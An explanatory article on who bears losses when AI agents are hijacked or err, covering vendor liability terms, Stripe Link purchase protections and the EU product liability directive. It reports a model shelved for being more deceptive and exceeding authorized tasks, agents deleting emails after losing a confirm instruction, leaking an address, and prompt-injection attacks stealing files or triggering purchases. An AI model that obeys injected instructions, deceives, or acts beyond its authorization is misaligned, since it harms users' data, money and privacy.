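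Test results can also keep a model from reaching users. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks.

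### What a user sees when deciding

Users are unlikely to see any of these rates before connecting a mailbox to an agent. Cowork's safety page says the chance of an attack is "non-zero". OpenAI's Elevated Risk label gives a reason for concern but no number. Anthropic published its Claude for Chrome figures in the pilot announcement, where a careful applicant could find them, but the later figures are mostly in blog posts and system cards that run to about 200 pages.

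Copying an attack success rate onto the permission screen wouldn't help users much. The rate measures how often attacks succeed, but a user's risk also depends on how often their agent meets one. If 1.4% of attacks succeed, an agent that meets ten a year has about a 13% chance of falling for at least one of them, while an agent that meets one every ten years has a yearly chance of about 0.14%.

Vendors have given only rough indications of how common attacks are. In its submission to NIST, Anthropic said that most attackers still made more money from phishing and ransomware than from targeting agents, and that it expected this to change. Anthropic could be more precise by publishing how many injections its classifiers flag per million pages. The classifiers already scan the emails and web pages that Claude reads, and Anthropic has used real traffic to measure their false alarms. The count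 would leave out attacks the classifiers missed, but it would give subscribers a first estimate of how often their agents encounter attacks.

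## Who is responsible when a warned-of risk comes true

Users who connect a mailbox to an agent are usually responsible for what the agent does with it, even if they were never shown how often attacks on such agents succeed. Vendors warn that their agents may make mistakes or be compromised by attacks, and their help pages and contracts leave most of the resulting losses with the user.

### Terms for Cowork and Dots

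Anthropic ends its Cowork safety article by telling users that they "remain responsible for all actions taken by Claude" on their behalf. This responsibility covers messages, purchases, data that Claude reads or changes, and anything Claude does on the user's desktop. It also covers scheduled tasks, although Anthropic acknowledges that users can't monitor them in real time. Users must also respect other websites' terms of service, including any limits on automated access.

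The section on Dots in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also makes owners responsible for a dot's actions and the content it shares. Owners must provide suitable oversight, which includes setting limits and reviewing the dot's communications, and must promptly report purchase errors to the bank or payment provider. Meta set similar terms for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that it acquired. According to the news report *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*, the new terms make people solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do.

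Anthropic and OpenAI both hold users responsible only for things the agent does "on your behalf". A user could argue that an agent hijacked by a hostile email was acting for the attacker. Neither company addresses this situation in its passages on responsibility, and winning the argument might not help the user much.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the contract for individuals outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, cap what the company would owe at $100 or whatever the user paid for the service over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Someone on a free plan could recover at most $100, and someone paying $200 a month for a year could recover up to $2,400. The terms also exclude damages for lost data, so an owner whose dot deleted ten years of email might get nothing. These limits apply only as far as the law allows.

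Users also agree to settle disputes individually through arbitration, unless they opt out within 30 days of opening an account. They can still go to small claims court, but they can't join a class action, which is the usual way to pursue a company over many small losses.

A preview label changes little for individual users, because OpenAI's ordinary terms for them already disclaim all warranties, including any against losing content. OpenAI provides alpha, preview, early access and beta services "as-is", without promising that content will be secure or won't be lost, and it offers Elevated Risk features outside its standard warranties. The labels matter more to businesses, because OpenAI promises many of them protection against certain copyright claims, but that protection doesn't cover beta services. This may be one reason it applied the beta label to Dots only for Enterprise customers.

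OpenAI also warns users, in capital letters, not to enable a connected app unless they know and trust it and have reviewed its terms and privacy policy. A user who connects ten of the more than 4,000 apps OpenAI advertises would have 20 documents to read.

### Purchases through Muse

Muse's users get some protection when the agent shops for them, because it can pay through Link, a payment service owned by Stripe. According to Stripe, the user approves the total for each purchase in the chat, and Muse never receives the underlying payment details. For shops that don't accept it, Link issues a single-use card limited to the approved purchase. A hijacked Muse would therefore have trouble giving away a card number or making purchases the user hadn't approved.

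Meta describes Muse as the first AI agent covered by Link's free purchase protections. Link's *What's covered with protections?* lists the limits for each type of claim. Link has separate rules for faulty charges on purchases made by any connected agent.

| Problem | Who may pay | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The item arrives damaged, goes missing or is stolen | Outside insurer | $500 per claim |
| The price drops after the purchase | Outside insurer | $500 per claim |
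| The shop charges for a return | Outside insurer | $250 per claim |
| The purchase qualifies for the refund guarantee, which is only for Muse | Outside insurer | $1,000 per claim |
| The user paid twice or never approved the charge | Link, case by case | $500 or the purchase price, whichever is lower |
| The agent chose the wrong product or shop | Not Link, which refers users to the agent's vendor | None |

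Most of these protections cover ordinary shopping problems, such as a parcel that never arrives. Link holds users responsible when an agent picks something they didn't intend. The insured benefits may still help indirectly, since a buyer who sends back the wrong coffee maker could claim the return fee, and perhaps the price, without showing whose mistake it was.

The refund guarantee also excludes many things people might ask an agent to buy. Link's *What’s not covered for refund guarantee protection?* lists perishables, airline and concert tickets, software, professional services, and used or custom-made goods. Meta suggests using Muse to book travel and plan a dinner party, but the guarantee wouldn't cover airline tickets or perishable food for the party.

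Stripe's *Link Purchase Protections* (2026) limits the program to US residents. Stripe can end the program at any time, and it owes the user nothing if the insurer refuses to pay. If an agent bought a $2,000 laptop without approval, Link itself would refund at most $500, and the buyer would have to pursue the rest through the shop or the bank.

An approved purchase is harder to undo. Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026) define a connected agent as an "electronic agent" under laws such as the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for US states, and make its transactions legally binding on the user. Douglas J. Wood, a media and technology lawyer, told CBS News that someone who gives an agent a card makes it an authorized user. If the agent overspends, he expects the card issuer to argue that the customer authorized it, and he says federal law would then offer no protection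 against the loss. His view is not a court ruling. A purchase prompted by hidden text on a web page would be a harder case, because the user never wanted it but may have approved the total.

Wood also said that customers can't sue the bot, so their only remedy is to cut it off. They could still complain to its vendor, as Link tells them to do when an agent makes an error. OpenAI tells the owners of Dots to take payment errors to the bank or payment provider. A customer with the wrong coffee maker could end up being referred from one company to another.

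The Muse arrangement works, within its limits, because insurers know roughly how often parcels break and what they cost. The protections don't cover leaked inboxes, for which nobody has comparable figures.

### The argument from informed choice

OpenAI defends Elevated Risk features by arguing that some people "may be comfortable taking on these risks" and should be able to decide for themselves. Users do know things a vendor can't, such as whether a folder holds the only copy of a thesis or old receipts, and how much an hour of saved work is worth to them.

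Chris Franco, the marketing entrepreneur who lets agents search his Gmail, has considered the risk and thinks the benefits outweigh it. If vendors had to withhold agents until no attack could succeed, he would lose a tool he values. That loss could be permanent, since OpenAI itself doubts anyone will fully solve prompt injection.

In an interview with CBS News, Matt Fredrikson of Gray Swan AI compared using an agent to hiring a human assistant. An employer who gives an assistant a company card accepts some risk and decides how much authority to hand over. Sandra Matz, a professor at Columbia Business School, said in the same article that guilt helps keep people from betraying an employer's trust, and that an agent feels none. An employer can also sue an assistant who steals, whereas a user whose agent goes wrong can make a claim only against the companies behind it, whose contracts limit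 what they owe.

To make an informed choice, users need some idea of how likely a loss is and how large it might be. Vendors rarely give those figures where users make the decision. Consent also requires a choice, and Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for people who had never chosen it. Permission prompts are also weak evidence of consent, since users approve nearly all of them.

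### Moving the cost to the user

The opposing argument is that warnings shift the consequences of an unsolved problem to the people least able to do anything about it. Hed Kovetz, the cybersecurity specialist who won't give commercial agents access to his email, believes that technology companies rushed them to market without enough security. OpenAI itself says in its note on Elevated Risk that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address prompt injection.

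A vendor can study attacks across millions of accounts and change the software for everyone, while a subscriber can only decide what to connect to the agent. The vendor can also spread the cost. Suppose an agent has ten million subscribers, and each year one in 100,000 loses $2,000 through no fault of their own. Compensating those 100 people would cost $200,000, or two cents per subscriber. Without compensation, each victim might lose the equivalent of a month's rent.

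But compensation creates problems beyond the expense. Some people would connect their most sensitive accounts more freely if they knew somebody else would pay for any losses, and others would invent losses. The value of a deleted inbox is also hard to estimate. Insurers, including Link's, handle these problems with caps, exclusions and demands for evidence, and a vendor could do the same for lost files. A small company might still find the risk too expensive.

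In its March 2026 submission to NIST, Anthropic argued that market incentives already push vendors toward better security, citing the security guarantees that large enterprises and regulated industries demand before they use agents for sensitive work. That is plausible for a hospital with a legal department, but a person paying $20 a month can't negotiate the contract and has few ways to find out whether one agent is safer than another.

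### Users who took precautions

Summer Yue's deleted emails are a difficult case for the argument from informed choice. She knew that agents make mistakes and had told OpenClaw to confirm before acting. By her account, the agent lost that instruction when it condensed its record. She had accepted that an agent might misjudge an email, but it is hard to believe she had also accepted that it might lose her instruction.

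Yue had not followed all the advice that vendors now give. A read-only connection would have prevented the deletions, but it would also have blocked any she approved. The agent's developers could have built a lock on deletions outside the model for every user, whereas Yue could only type an instruction and hope it lasted. This supports the argument that warnings unfairly shift the burden to users, at least for safeguards that an ordinary user can't build.

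PromptArmor's attack on Cowork in January 2026 is even harder to reconcile with informed choice. The attack was only a demonstration, but it showed that a careful subscriber could have given Claude a separate folder, kept the default network limits and still had the files in that folder stolen. Anthropic reportedly knew of the flaw before it released Cowork, but users couldn't accept a risk they didn't know about.

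The argument that users made an informed choice is stronger when they knew what they were granting. Matt Robb chose "allow always", and Muse then sent out his home address. Even he misunderstood what he had approved, but he could have chosen a narrower permission. It seems fair to hold users responsible for access they knowingly grant, and vendors for known flaws and for safeguards that don't work as described, but the contracts don't make this distinction.

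### How EU law treats a warning

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not at fault. It replaces a 1985 law. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states must put the rules into national law by December 9, 2026. The rules apply to products placed on the market after that date.

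Under the directive, software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The directive also covers free products that a company supplies as part of its business. It could therefore apply to an agent like Muse, which is free for most uses, if Meta offered it in the EU.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider all the circumstances, including labeling, instructions and reasonably foreseeable use. They consider what the public at large may expect, not what a particular customer had read on a help page. A warning is therefore relevant, but it "cannot be considered sufficient to make an otherwise defective product safe". A manufacturer also can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

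Anthropic's statement that the chance of an attack is "non-zero" therefore wouldn't settle a case against it. The company could still argue that no agent resists every attack and that the public isn't entitled to expect one that does. A court would have to decide how much resistance is enough. The claimant couldn't win just by pointing to a safer agent, because a better product or a later update doesn't by itself make a product defective.

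The directive is fairly lenient toward inattentive users. Its definition of foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and it gives the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. A person who clicks "Allow" on the fiftieth prompt of the day seems similar. Anthropic would find it hard to call this unforeseeable because it has published figures on how often its own users do it.

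A warning can even weaken a vendor's defense. Manufacturers can escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. A company that has warned about prompt injection for two years could hardly claim that. It also couldn't escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after release if the cause was software under its control or the lack of an update needed for safety. The attacker's role doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability either.

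The user's own fault can reduce or remove the vendor's liability. The directive gives the example of someone who negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented the damage. A vendor would probably argue that a user who ignored its advice to keep backups or approve risky actions manually was also negligent. The safety advice may therefore matter more in deciding how much compensation a user receives than in deciding whether the agent was defective. Courts will have to decide when a user's lapse in concentration counts as negligence.

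Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which would be hard for someone who can't see why an agent acted as it did. A court can order the vendor to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the vendor doesn't comply. If technical complexity still makes the proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI works.

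A manufacturer can't limit or exclude this liability by contract, and national law can't cap it. A clause limiting damages to $100 would therefore have no effect on a claim under the directive.

### The losses it covers

Under the European Union's directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for certain kinds of damage, which excludes many of the harms that vendors warn about. The table covers cases where a court has found the agent defective.

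| What goes wrong | Compensation under the directive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes family photos that exist nowhere else | Yes, for material losses | The data were not for professional use |
| An agent deletes photos that the owner can restore for free from a backup | Probably not | There is usually no material loss |
| An agent deletes files used partly for work | No | Any professional use rules out a claim for lost data |
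| A hidden instruction makes an agent leak bank statements | Not for the leak itself | Data protection law deals with leaks |
| An agent pays the wrong person | No | Purely financial loss is not enough |
| An agent enters the wrong date for a medication and someone falls ill | Yes | The directive covers personal injury |

The victim of the most familiar example of prompt injection, an email that tricks an agent into transferring $1,000, would have no claim under the directive. Other laws might help, since the directive leaves contract claims, national liability rules and data protection rights in place. Of the everyday harms, the directive deals best with accidental deletion, but Yue couldn't have claimed for her inbox if she used those emails even partly for work. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity, which could rule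 out claims over some agents that people install themselves.

Anthropic released Cowork months before the new rules' starting date of December 9, and the 1985 directive continues to apply to products already on the market. Lawyers have disagreed about whether that directive covers software at all, which is one reason the EU replaced it. A substantial modification, including a software update, can bring an older product under the new rules. Broadly, the modification must change the product's purpose, type or performance in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and it must create or increase a hazard. Letting an agent control the whole screen might qualify, unless the vendor had planned for it from the beginning. It is unclear how courts will apply this test to a cloud service that changes every few weeks.

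### What governments have been asked to do

NIST, which publishes guidance on securing computer systems, asked the public for information about the particular risks of AI agents. In its response, Anthropic argued that the existing guidance deals with outside attackers and deliberate misuse but not with a working agent that harms its owner. The seven examples in NIST's guide to handling security incidents all begin with "an attacker", and NIST's draft guidance on misuse of AI models explicitly leaves out accidents.

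Anthropic gave the example of a user who asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a particular person. The user wants to delete only the emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every email that meets either. In another example, an agent without email access passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Anthropic said such failures were neither conventional bugs nor "user errors".

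That description is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's Cowork article, which makes users responsible for the data Claude modifies. A person can be responsible for a loss without being at fault, so the two don't strictly contradict each other. But the EU directive places responsibility without fault on the manufacturer, while the article places it on the customer.

Much of the advice in Anthropic's submission is for companies that deploy agents. Anthropic recommends running agents in sandboxes, giving them only the access a task needs, and keeping one session's memory from contaminating another. It argues that organizations focus too much on whether an attacker could fool the model and too little on how much damage that would do. This is good advice for households too, but they have to rely on vendors to carry out most of it.

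Anthropic wants the government to focus on measurement, shared data and voluntary standards instead of technical mandates. It has a commercial interest in avoiding mandates, but its argument has some support. It warned NIST that people who face hundreds of approval prompts stop reading them. A law requiring a prompt for every action could have forced vendors to keep a weak safeguard.

Voluntary standards, however, help an injured customer less than mandatory rules do. Under the EU directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Breaking voluntary guidance creates no such presumption, so a preference for guidance over mandatory rules also affects who pays for the damage.

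Anthropic suggested that NIST specify what protection people can reasonably count on when they connect an agent to outside tools that act for them. A published answer would also be useful outside the US. European courts will soon have to decide how much safety the public is entitled to expect from an agent, and most of the descriptions now available come from companies that sell agents.
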